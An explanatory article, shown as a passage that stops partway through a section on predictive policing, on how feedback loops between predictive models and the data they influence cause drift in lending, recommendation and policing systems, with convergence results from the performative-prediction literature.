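# How Predictive Feedback Moves Deployed AI Systems Away from Their Design, and How to Track It

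## How can a deployed system move away from its design?

Predictive analytics uses past and current data to estimate how likely outcomes are, usually to guide a decision about a person, place or item. Banks estimate how likely applicants are to repay, hospitals how likely patients are to return after discharge, and online shops how likely products are to be clicked. Much of this work now relies on machine learning, in which a program fits a formula to recorded examples instead of following rules that a person wrote.

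When an organisation acts on a model's score, the action can change what happens next. The organisation then uses records of what happened to judge the model and build the next one. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data it later receives as input, as training data or as the measure of its success. After enough cycles, the system may behave in ways that nobody chose. Drift from design is a growing gap between what a deployed system does and what its creators specified or intended, whether or not anyone has changed its model.

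### One loan, once round the loop

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It has records of past borrowers, each with some features (income, debts, years in the job, a credit score) and an outcome, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. A program fits a model to these records, a function *f* that turns the features *x* into an estimate *ŷ* of the probability of repayment. For each new applicant, the bank computes *ŷ* = *f*(*x*) and lends if the estimate is above a threshold, say 0.85, and refuses if it is below. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes insurance, hiring, college admission and criminal risk assessment with the same structure, and identifies the difficulty they share, which is that the outcome is unknown when the decision is made.

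The borrower later repays or doesn't, and the bank adds the features and the outcome to its records. At some point the bank fits the model again and deploys the new version. This step, called retraining, completes the feedback loop.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, draw this process as a chain of blocks, as control engineers do. A bank could easily overlook two features of the chain. First, it begins before the application, with whatever brings a person to the bank. Second, the records don't include a person's underlying capacity to repay, which is what the bank cares about. Income and credit score are proxies for that capacity, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for it. The recorded outcome is also a proxy, since a reliable person can default after an accident.

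A loop exists only where the decision affects some earlier block of the chain, so retraining alone does not create one. A bank could refit its model every month and still run what engineers call an open-loop system if its decisions had no influence on the incoming records.

### Outputs, function and effects

Someone who complains that the bank's system has drifted could mean that the model's outputs on fixed inputs have changed, that the system now performs a different function in its setting, or that its effects on people have changed. Any one of these can easily happen without the others.

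Outputs are the easiest to check. The bank keeps a thousand old applications, scores them with last year's model and this year's, and compares the results. If nobody has changed the model, the scores match exactly.

But suppose the bank bought the model to help its loan officers pick out borderline applications for a closer reading. A year later the officers are short of time and reject every application that scores under 0.85 without reading it. The marketing department has found the scores in a shared database and uses them to decide who is mailed credit card offers, and the pricing team has begun to use them to set interest rates. The model is frozen and the file of old applications shows no change, yet the system now does several jobs that nobody designed it for. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described the software side of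 this from their experience at Google. They called a program like the marketing department's an "undeclared consumer", a system that uses a model's output as input without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. They noted that engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal unless access controls stop them.

Conversely, the system's outputs on fixed inputs can change because the bank has kept it to its purpose of estimating the chance of repayment. Wages and prices rise by a quarter over some years, so an income that once left a comfortable margin no longer does. When the bank refits its model, the same application gets a lower score. An auditor who looked only at the file of old applications would raise a false alarm.

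A system's effects on people can change even when its outputs and function stay the same. When a town's twelve lenders each use a different model, an applicant refused by one loses an afternoon and can try another. If the other eleven license the first lender's model, the same score and refusal shut the applicant out of credit, even though the first lender has changed nothing.

So showing that the model has or hasn't changed proves little about whether the system has drifted from its design. To distinguish drift from maintenance, an investigator needs to compare later versions with a baseline, a fixed record of the system's purpose, data and behaviour at approval.

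### Recessions and interest rates

In a recession, people with a given income and debt load default more often than before, so a bank's old model overestimates their chance of repaying. This is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the outcome that a model predicts, written as the conditional probability P(*y* | *x*). Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*) alone. For example, a new university opens and the bank gets many more young applicants, but young applicants with given features repay as often as before. Usage of these terms is loose, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses "concept drift" for any change in the process that generates the data and "concept shift" for the narrower meaning given here.

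The bank causes some changes itself, though it did not cause the recession. Fybish and Susnjak open with the standard case, in which a bank judges an applicant to be a high risk and therefore lends at a higher rate. The higher rate increases the instalments, which makes default more likely.

Suppose, for example, that 80 of 1,000 borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, but the model wrongly puts their risk at 12%. The bank charges them a few points more interest, which raises their instalments, and 120 of them default, exactly as the model predicted. If the bank then refits the model on these records, the new model will also put the risk of similar borrowers at 12%, and the records will seem to strongly support that estimate.

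A prediction of this kind is self-fulfilling because it makes the predicted outcome more likely, whereas a self-negating prediction makes it less likely. If the bank had instead telephoned the same 1,000 people and offered to spread their payments, perhaps only 50 would have defaulted. The model would then have looked badly wrong because the bank had used its predictions to prevent defaults. Refitting the model on those records would lower the estimated risk of the people who needed the call. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example, in which a warning that a patient will be readmitted triggers the follow-up care that prevents it. Both kinds are forms of performative prediction, in which people or institutions act on a prediction and so change the data it is about.

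Pagan and colleagues also use the interest-rate case. In both works it is an illustration rather than a measurement, so it doesn't show how many defaults a given rise in rates would add in a real loan book.

A recession and a self-fulfilling price can both lead to more defaults among people with given features. To tell the two causes apart, the bank would have to know what those borrowers would have done at the ordinary rate. Its records don't contain this information, but a holdout group, a set of cases deliberately kept free of the model's influence, can provide it at a cost. The two causes can also reinforce each other. Defaults rise in a recession, the refitted model marks more people as risky, the bank charges them more, and the higher rates cause some of the next round of defaults.

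### Five ways back into the system

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which block of the chain the decision affects. They identify five types, which they checked against 24 papers, and they claim completeness only for the cases in that literature. They also simulated each loop on a hypothetical online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a model decides who sees a certain item and the platform retrains it after every round. The simulations are very simple, but their results differ in direction, which suggests that not every loop makes things worse.

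In a **sampling loop**, the decision changes who turns up next. If the bank refuses most applicants from one district, people there hear about it and stop applying. The applicant pool then includes fewer of them, and the next model fits them worse because it has fewer examples. This distortion is representation bias, a mismatch between the data and the population the bank is supposed to serve. It can be hard to notice. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition products that work poorly for non-native speakers. Those speakers give up on the products, and the incoming recordings then come from native speakers. In their simulation, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and each newcomer was more likely to belong to whichever group was then larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there.

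In the **individual loop**, a decision changes the person it is about. A loan for a van may let a plumber take on more work, while a refusal may send him to a more expensive lender and into deeper debt. When he applies again, the bank receives an accurate record of his finances, which are partly the result of its earlier decision. Pagan and colleagues connect this loop with historical bias, where data correctly describe a world shaped by earlier unfair treatment. One unlucky refusal can put somebody at a lasting disadvantage even if the bank measures every relevant attribute perfectly.

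A **feature loop** changes the data recorded about a person without necessarily changing the person. A borrower's credit score rises when he repays and falls when he defaults, but the score of an applicant whom the bank refused stays the same. Two equally reliable people on either side of the threshold will therefore look different the next time they apply. The altered record becomes an input to later predictions, and it can make the proxy a worse measure of what it stands for (measurement bias). But a feature loop also corrected an error in the simulation. The platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from zero to one. As users responded to what they saw, their records gained new, accurate information, and after 50,000 steps the error was close to zero.

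The **model loop** affects the training set. The bank learns how a loan turned out only if it made the loan, so the pair (*x*, *y*) enters the records only for accepted applicants. This is another source of representation bias. If the bank also tests its model on these records, the test leaves out refused applicants too. In the simulation, the prediction error vanished quickly for the group that the platform often served. It took far longer to vanish for the other group, and did so only because random noise in the data let a few of that group's members past the threshold.

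The interest-rate example is an **outcome loop**, in which the decision alters the outcome before anyone observes it. The bank treats a default that its own rate helped to cause as a fact about the borrower. This is again measurement bias, but in the outcome rather than the features. Pagan and colleagues add that the loop closes only if the bank uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain or evaluate its model. A bank that sets punishing rates and never looks at the results still harms borrowers, but there is no feedback loop. When the simulated platform's decisions raised or lowered the probability of a click by 20%, its predictions matched the observed clicks but ended about 0.2 above the real interest of one group and 0.2 below that of the other.

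All five can occur at once in lending. A single refusal might discourage neighbours from applying, hurt the applicant's finances, create a gap in the credit record and leave the training set without an outcome for that applicant.

Applicants also react on purpose. Pagan and colleagues speak of adversarial loops where people respond strategically to a decision rule in order to get a better result, and in their 24 papers such behaviour appears only in the individual and feature loops. Someone who opens several credit lines because this raises his score has improved his record and not his capacity to repay. Someone who pays down her debts for the same reason has improved both. The word "adversarial" sits oddly on her, since she has done just what the bank would want. (The more common name in the literature, strategic classification, carries less of an accusation.)

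These two applicants affect the model very differently. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, point out that manipulating features changes both the mix of applicants and the relation between features and repayment, whereas real improvement, under the usual assumptions, changes only the mix. Gaming therefore causes concept drift, and honest effort causes covariate shift. A model can keep working despite a good deal of honest effort but not much gaming, because a long list of credit lines no longer indicates the same thing about repayment. The two are harder to tell apart than this suggests, and Pagan and colleagues complain that many papers model a change in people's qualifications when only a change in the observed features seems to be intended.

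The terms "positive" and "negative" feedback have two meanings. Engineers use them for loops that amplify or dampen their input, while others use them for loops with good or bad results. An engineer would therefore call a loop that steadily raises reoffending "positive", while a social worker would call it "negative". Pagan and colleagues mostly avoid the terms and ask whether the system settles into a stable state and whether that state is desirable.

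### The missing repayments

The model loop operates even if nobody reacts to anything. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because there was no loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him.

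*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two kinds of missing outcome. The outcome may exist but be hidden, as when a patient has a disease that no one has tested for, or it may never occur. A refused loan is closer to the second kind, because a hospital could test every patient, but a bank can't observe whether an applicant would have repaid a loan it never made. If the applicant borrows elsewhere, the other lender's records are a rough substitute, since they reflect that lender's terms and price.

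Outcomes are often missing for most of the records. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives figures for the 2012 business of LendingClub, an American company that arranged loans between private individuals. Out of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans whose result is known, and 8,644 of those ended in default. The other 337,277 applications, about 86% of the total, were refused, so there was no repayment to observe. The inputs are not fully comparable either, because the amount recorded for an issued loan may reflect a reduction by the credit department, while the amount for a rejected application is what the person requested.

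According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), financial institutions nonetheless train and evaluate their scoring models on previously accepted applicants. Evaluating them this way is more worrying than training them this way, because a bank that knew its model was poor on refused applicants could at least be careful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* reports findings that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

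Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only the range of models the bank is willing to consider limits how bad this can get. In their example, every applicant would repay. Each applicant carries a single mark, plus or minus, and nine in ten carry a minus. The model has one adjustable number, a weight θ between 0 and some maximum *B*, which raises the score of the plus applicants and lowers the score of the minus applicants by the same amount. The bank lends to anyone whose score is at least zero.

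With complete data the best weight is 0, because any positive weight underrates nine tenths of the population. At a weight of 0 everyone scores zero and everyone gets a loan. But suppose the bank starts with a weight slightly above 0. It then lends only to the plus applicants, all of whom repay. In the accepted cases, a plus always goes with repayment, and there are no minus applicants to count against a larger weight, so refitting raises θ all the way to *B*. If *B* is 3, the new model gives plus applicants a 95% chance of repaying and minus applicants 5%, when both should be 100%. This happens even though the population never reacted to the model and the bank made no arithmetic mistake.

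The example is contrived and shows only what can happen. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, looked for a milder version in real loan data from Taiwan, China and the United States. They simulated a bank that starts with a random set of 6,000 to 60,000 clients, depending on the data. In each later round, a random batch of new people applies, the current model picks those it classes as likely to repay, and the bank adds only those people to its records before it retrains the model. For comparison, they kept an "oracle" model with access to all the data.

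Accuracy fell slightly over the rounds, but precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) and recall (the share of good payers whom the model identifies) both rose. Scarone and Baeza-Yates call this an illusion because an observer would conclude that the system was improving while the selection bias in its data steadily worsened. This happens because the bank finds out about every bad loan it makes but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

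The result has two limitations. First, everyone in these datasets had been a borrower, so applicants who were refused loans are missing even from the data that Scarone and Baeza-Yates treat as complete, and the real gap could be wider than the simulated one. Second, repayment in the simulation comes from the old records, so the bank's decisions cannot affect it. The study isolates the model loop and does not test the effects of prices or strategic applicants.

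### Loops that pass through someone else's system

Everything above assumes a single bank whose decisions feed back into its own model. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues called this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They thought such loops were hard to analyse but at least a recognisable statistical problem. They worried more about hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through their effects on the world.

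One of their examples is a web page on which one system chooses the products to display and another chooses the reviews to show beside them. When engineers improve the product system, visitors click differently on both the products and the reviews. The review system adjusts to the new clicks, which changes what visitors do with the products. In the other example, two investment companies have separate models of the stock market. An improvement or a bug in one model changes that company's bids, which move the prices that the other model uses as data. This can happen even if the companies share no code and don't know of each other. Sculley and colleagues add that all feedback loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when a company updates its models infrequently.

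Lending has the same structure. Suppose one bank tightens its threshold and the people it refuses apply to a second bank. The second bank's applicants become riskier and its defaults rise, so it retrains its model and tightens its own threshold, and some of its former customers apply to the first bank. Staff at each bank would see their applicants getting riskier, find no cause in their own system, and probably blame the economy. Each bank's change is an outside change to the other, and the full loop is visible only in both banks' records combined, which neither bank has.

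## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it run away?

When a bank keeps refitting its model on repayments that its interest rates have influenced, the model may stop changing, swing between two versions, or move further from its starting point with each refit. Which of these happens depends mostly on how strongly the data respond to the model.

Economists debated a version of this problem long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a public forecast of prices can still come true, and Herbert Simon argued the same for elections.

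Suppose a pollster announces a candidate's share of the vote, and the announcement sways some voters. If we plot the resulting share against the announced share and the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, somewhere from 0 to 100%. That point is a self-consistent forecast. The question that matters for retraining is whether a pollster who keeps correcting last time's error will ever reach that forecast, and its existence doesn't guarantee this.

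### From a model to the data it produces

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a model by its parameters θ, the adjustable numbers in its formula. A distribution map *D* gives, for each θ, the distribution of features and outcomes that appears after someone deploys that model. Textbook machine learning assumes that *D*(θ) is the same for every θ.

The map doesn't specify why the data change, so it covers both the bank's higher interest rates and its strategic applicants. But it assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often the bank has used it before. This assumption fits poorly with a borrower whose debts build up from one refusal to the next, and later researchers have extended the theory to such cases.

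A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model θ does on a data point *z*. The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E over *z* ~ *D*(θ) of ℓ(*z*; θ)

The parameters θ determine both the predictions and the data, but retraining accounts only for their effect on the predictions. It takes the data from the last deployment as given and finds the θ with the lowest average loss on that data.

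A stable model, or stable point, is unchanged by retraining because it is already the best fit to the data its deployment produces. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased-coin example to show that these can be different models.

Each coin is marked plus or minus. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ for a plus coin and 0.5 − θ for a minus coin, and the prediction affects how the coin lands. Suppose a plus coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and a minus coin with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable model solves 0.5 + θ = 0.7 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. It predicts heads with probability 0.75 for a plus coin, and 75% of plus coins land heads.

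The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts that about 83% of plus coins will land heads, but only 77% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because more extreme predictions make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to guess.

"Optimal" therefore means optimal for whoever makes the predictions. A lender could reduce its prediction error by charging doubtful borrowers so much that nearly all of them default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, meaning that the model changes the data in a way that makes them easier to predict, and distinguish it from learning, in which the model fits the present data better.

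Retraining does not deliberately steer the population, because each round does not account for the effect of the next deployment. It can still settle at a stable point, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber because the data collected there never contradict the model. An operator can check for stability by fitting the best model to current data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. The operator cannot check for optimality this way, because it has no data on what would have happened under models it never deployed.

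### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters are a certain distance apart, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

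The other two quantities describe the loss. The average loss is like a valley with the best model at the bottom. The strong convexity γ is the valley's minimum curvature, so a large γ means steep sides and a well-defined bottom. The smoothness β is a limit on how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

To see why the condition works, suppose we deploy two models that are one unit apart. The resulting data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the two loss valleys differ by at most εβ. Since the valleys have curvature of at least γ, their bottoms, which are the refitted models, are at most εβ/γ apart.

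If that ratio is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so every other model must move towards it. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth. With a ratio of 0.95, cutting it to a hundredth takes about 90 rounds, or 90 years for a bank that refits once a year. Convergence describes the limit of infinitely many rounds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in practice, people stop once the updates fall below some chosen size.

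If any one of the three assumptions fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never converges. For example, when the loss is a sloping straight line, it has no curvature, and the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. However small ε is, the data's response to the model can reverse the slope, so that retraining jumps between the two ends forever.

A system that violates the condition may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues ran a credit-scoring simulation with 18,357 people from a public data set, who could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. The parameter ε set how easily they could make such changes. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large, as the theory predicts, but only the value 0.01 satisfied the condition.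 A gentler procedure, which adjusts the model by a single small step in each round, also converged for small values, although none of the values they tried satisfied its stricter condition. An ε too large for the theorem therefore removes the guarantee that retraining will settle, but does not show that it will run away.

The simulation used real records for the starting population, but Perdomo and colleagues chose the rule for how people changed their features, and repayment did not change in response. It tests the mathematics but does not estimate ε for an actual lender.

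The main theorem also assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution after each deployment. Perdomo and colleagues extend it to samples, but the number of data points their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong with a sample of existing users when the wider population also reacts to the model. In its worst case, the sample's reaction makes the predictions come true while the population's reaction makes them false, so the model looks accurate on the sample even though it is failing on the population.

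Where the condition holds comfortably, retraining also does fairly well by the operator's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes as the data shift. When the data respond strongly to the model, this bound is too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can then be far from optimal. They propose minimising the performative risk directly and identify conditions that make this tractable.

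### Cutoffs and alternating models

The theorem requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, object that this rules out many ordinary uses in medicine and education, where staff act when a score crosses a cutoff. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, which assign extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

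An extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, recast here as a school, shows how retraining can fail to settle when outcomes jump as the prediction crosses a threshold. The school predicts what share of a year group will graduate. If the prediction is below one half, it provides extra help and everyone graduates. Otherwise it provides none and nobody graduates. After a prediction of 0, the school provides help and the refitted model predicts 1. The school then withdraws the help, and the next model predicts 0 again. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever because no stable model exists.

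Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the problem changes abruptly from easy to hard as the ratio εβ/γ passes 1. Just above 1, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the operator keep the models from all the rounds so far and pick one at random for each deployment. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove, without assuming anything about how people respond, that the mixture becomes stable whenever the models come from a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss ends up about as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Many standard methods qualify, including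 small gradient steps and, for strongly convex losses, refitting on all the data collected so far.

In the school example, refitting on the full history instead of the latest year group makes the predictions approach one half. Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods are naturally stabilising and prevent runaway loops.

That conclusion holds for the models but not necessarily for the people. As the school's predictions settle near one half, they still alternate between falling above and below the cutoff, so one year group gets help and graduates, and the next gets none and fails. The students' results swing as widely as before, even though the operator sees a model that hardly changes.

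### Watch time and the stable signal

While most of these results concern whether retraining settles, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what it settles on and what happens when the model's influence is large. He assumes that part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model.

His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Write *f* for the predicted watch time in minutes. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, and prominence brings more viewing, so the average watch time is

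*s* + *b f*

The stable signal *s* is the part that comes from the video itself. The feedback strength *b* is the number of extra minutes that each predicted minute produces.

The platform now refits with squared loss, and adds a penalty *d* on large predictions. (Engineers normally add such a penalty, called regularisation, so that a model doesn't fit accidents of the sample.) For each video, it looks for the number *a* that minimises the average of (*a* − *y*)² + *d a*², where *y* is the observed watch time. Write *m* for the average of *y*. The derivative is 2(*a* − *m*) + 2*d a*, which is zero at *a* = *m*/(1 + *d*). Since *m* = *s* + *b f*, the update is

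next *f* = (*s* + *b f*) / (1 + *d*)

Retraining leaves the prediction unchanged when *f* = *s*/(1 + *d* − *b*), and each round multiplies the prediction's distance from that value by *b*/(1 + *d*). Retraining therefore converges when |*b*| is below 1 + *d*.

Take a video with *s* = 10 minutes and start from a prediction of 10.

| Retraining round | *b* = 0.5, *d* = 0 | *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0 | *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0.5 |
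|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 23.8 |
| Limit | 20 | none | 33.3 |

With *b* = 0.5, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, and visitors watch for 20 minutes. Half of that comes from the video and half from the platform's promotion of it. With *b* = 1.2, each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of viewing, so predictions and viewing times grow without limit. A penalty of 0.5 stops the growth.

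However, the penalty also makes the model's predictions permanently too low. When the prediction settles at 33.3 minutes, visitors watch for 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50 minutes, so the prediction is a third too low. An engineer who judged the model by its accuracy would be tempted to remove the penalty, even though it keeps the model stable.

A strong self-negating loop also fails the condition. Drivers crowd onto a road forecast to be quiet and avoid one forecast to be busy, so *b* is negative for traffic forecasts. At *b* = −0.5, the predictions overshoot in alternating directions but eventually settle. When *b* is below −1 and there is no penalty, the swings grow with each retraining.

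Nobody can watch for an unlimited time, so in practice the straight-line response would flatten or the predictions would reach a ceiling. Suppose the platform caps its predictions at 60 minutes and uses no penalty. With *b* = 1.2, retraining pushes the prediction up to 60 and leaves it there. Visitors would then watch for 82 minutes, and 60 is the closest permitted value, so the model satisfies the definition of a stable point even though its prediction has risen as far as the cap allows. A stability theorem that assumes a bounded range of models, as most of Farina and Perdomo's applications do, does not distinguish this case from one in which the prediction settles at a sensible value.

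For one video, Hardt's condition is the same as the 2020 condition. With squared loss, the sensitivity is |*b*|, and the penalty raises the ratio of convexity to smoothness from 1 to 1 + *d*. Perdomo and colleagues had already suggested such a penalty to obtain convergence. Hardt adds that deployment may change how often each kind of video appears in the data in almost any way without affecting the update, and that if *b* is the same for every video, retraining multiplies every stable signal by the same factor, 1/(1 + *d* − *b*). This changes the signals' values but keeps their order.

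Hardt also covers platforms that need only the order of the predictions, and so can rescale them all to a fixed overall size after each round. The ranking then converges to that of the stable signal for any positive *b*, however large, unless the first model pointed in exactly the opposite direction. In his example, display rank accounts for 90% of a click and the item's quality for 10%, yet the items still end up ranked by quality. By his bound, the gap between the predictions and the stable signal (measured as the tangent of half the angle between them) shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so cutting it to a hundredth takes up to 44 rounds. That is about six weeks for a platform that retrains every day and nearly four years for one that retrains every month.

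### A settled model with the wrong ranking

The preserved order depends on every item having the same feedback strength. In practice, a prominent position probably helps some videos more than others. A short clip that plays automatically may gain much more from being at the top of the page than a long lecture would.

Hardt allows for this by giving each item its own *b*. Each prediction then settles at its own *s*/(1 + *d* − *b*), and he notes that the results need not line up with the stable signal. Under his formula, two items can even swap order. Suppose item A has *s* = 10 and *b* = 0.2, item B has *s* = 8 and *b* = 0.5, and there is no penalty. A settles at 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes and B at 8/0.5 = 16. If the platform starts with the correct values of 10 and 8, both predictions are 12 minutes after one round. After the second, B's prediction is 14 and A's is 12.4, and B's remains higher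 from then on.

If the designers wanted to put the better video first, the system has drifted from its design, but nothing in its records would show this. Both values of *b* easily meet the convergence condition, the model has stopped changing, and its predictions are exactly right, since visitors do spend 12.5 minutes on A and 16 on B. The usual warning signs, a rise in prediction error or a large change on retraining, would not appear.

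The penalty puts A back in front once *d* is above 0.7. With *d* = 1, the predictions for A and B are about 5.6 and 5.3 minutes, but visitors then watch for about 11.1 and 10.7 minutes, roughly twice as long as predicted. A team that chose *d* by testing which value gave the most accurate predictions would choose zero and get the wrong ranking. Rescaling is no safer, because Hardt's extension of that result to uneven feedback requires the feedback to leave the direction of the stable signal unchanged, and the feedback on A and B changes it.

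Perdomo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them. He also proves that such predictions are often undesirable, so accuracy is a weak test of a system that can help bring about what it predicts.

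The stable signal also differs from the design goal. Hardt suggests that *s* might represent a video's quality, but mathematically it is the part of watch time that doesn't respond to the model. If misleading titles hold people's attention wherever the platform puts them, their effect is part of *s*, and retraining will preserve it.

### When predictions replace the records

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies a loop in which predictions enter the data directly, as when sellers list houses at the price a valuation model suggests. It treats the loop as a dynamical system, a rule that turns each state into the next. The state is the distribution of the data, but in practice the paper tracks the distribution of the model's errors, the differences between recorded and predicted values.

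The main theorem of Veprikov and colleagues applies when a scaled curve bounds the error distribution from above in every round. If the scale factor grows without limit, all the errors pile up at zero, which they call a positive feedback loop. If it shrinks to zero, the errors spread out until no value is more likely than any other, which they call error amplification. If it levels off between these extremes, the distribution stays as it was.

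They tested this on two synthetic data sets, each with 2,000 items and ten features, using three versions of linear regression. At every step the program took an item and, with a probability called usage, replaced its true value with one drawn at random around the model's prediction. A second setting, adherence, controlled how widely the new values scattered. At 0 the new value equaled the prediction. Despite the name, higher adherence moved values further from the prediction on average, in proportion to the model's latest measured error. The program refitted the model at regular intervals.

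With usage 1 and adherence 0, the errors collapsed towards zero. With usage 1 and adherence 3, they kept growing because the noise in each generation of records was larger than the error measured on the previous generation. With usage 0.1 and adherence 0.9, the error distribution hardly changed. Across the full range of settings, nearly every combination moved clearly towards smaller or larger errors.

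The vanishing error would please anyone who was watching a dashboard, but it is no achievement. Once predictions have replaced the records, the model is marking its own work. Hardt's equation gives the same result with *s* = 0 and *b* = 1, where the next prediction simply equals the last one and a bad first model is as permanent as a good one. When usage is 0.1, nine in ten new records still come from outside, and they act as a stable signal. (Hardt applies this reasoning to language models trained partly on generated text.)

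Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are narrow, using no real data and no model more complicated than a linear one. Their invented rule for how users follow predictions is at least as important a restriction. The experiments confirm that the two limits can occur under that rule, but they don't measure how often deployed systems approach either one.

### How far the reassurance goes

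Hardt's result shows that repeated retraining can remove the first model's errors and recover the ranking, even when the model influences the outcome far more than the thing it is supposed to measure does. This is a good answer to the simplest version of many researchers' fear that feedback loops will amplify whatever bias a model starts with. It doesn't rule out runaway loops in deployed systems, because Hardt's assumptions exclude several of the cases that cause the most concern.

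Hardt's result requires an outside signal, *s*, that the model cannot influence. If years of recommendations change what people enjoy, *s* is partly a product of the system. Hardt also proves a version in which both *s* and *b* vary over time. The first model's influence still fades if the feedback stays within the limit, but there may be no fixed point, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the changing signal is a good one to follow.

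The basic argument also assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit each kind of item separately, and a linear response. Hardt relaxes some of these assumptions. The argument still works for an S-shaped response if the loss function matches it, and he proves convergence for a simple linear model that learns from one example per deployment. He also shows that an operator could work out *b* from successive versions of the model. The theory still doesn't cover a response that jumps at a cutoff.

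*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several decision makers who all try to predict the same outcome. Under some conditions they settle on a good solution together. When they update too aggressively, the system becomes unstable and can even become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different paths. Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures extend to several learners, but again only an average over many models becomes stable. Two banks that react to each other's rejected applicants could satisfy the theorem while each kept changing its lending policy every year.

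Common support, as Hardt calls it, may be the assumption that fails most often. It requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, with its outcome, whatever the model predicts. A video that a platform ranks low still gets a few viewers, so the platform can find out that it was wrong. But a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, which is why the lending model in Valdrighi and colleagues' example ran to the edge of its permitted range. The best-known runaway model, an urn model of police patrols, has the same gap, because officers add to the records only the crime they find where the model has sent them.

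## What happens when predictions decide where police look for crime?

Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crime to forecast where crime is likely next, so that police can patrol there. Person-based systems score individuals instead. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview from the R Street Institute, traces the term "predictive policing" to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. The place-based form extends hot spots policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and officers patrol the clusters.

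Police learn about some crimes, such as burglary, when someone phones to report them. They usually learn about others, such as drug possession, only when an officer stops and searches somebody. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind reported incidents and the second discovered incidents. Discovered incidents depend directly on where the model sends officers, which is why Pagan and colleagues class policing with lending as a case of the model loop. But the police still receive reports from streets they don't patrol.

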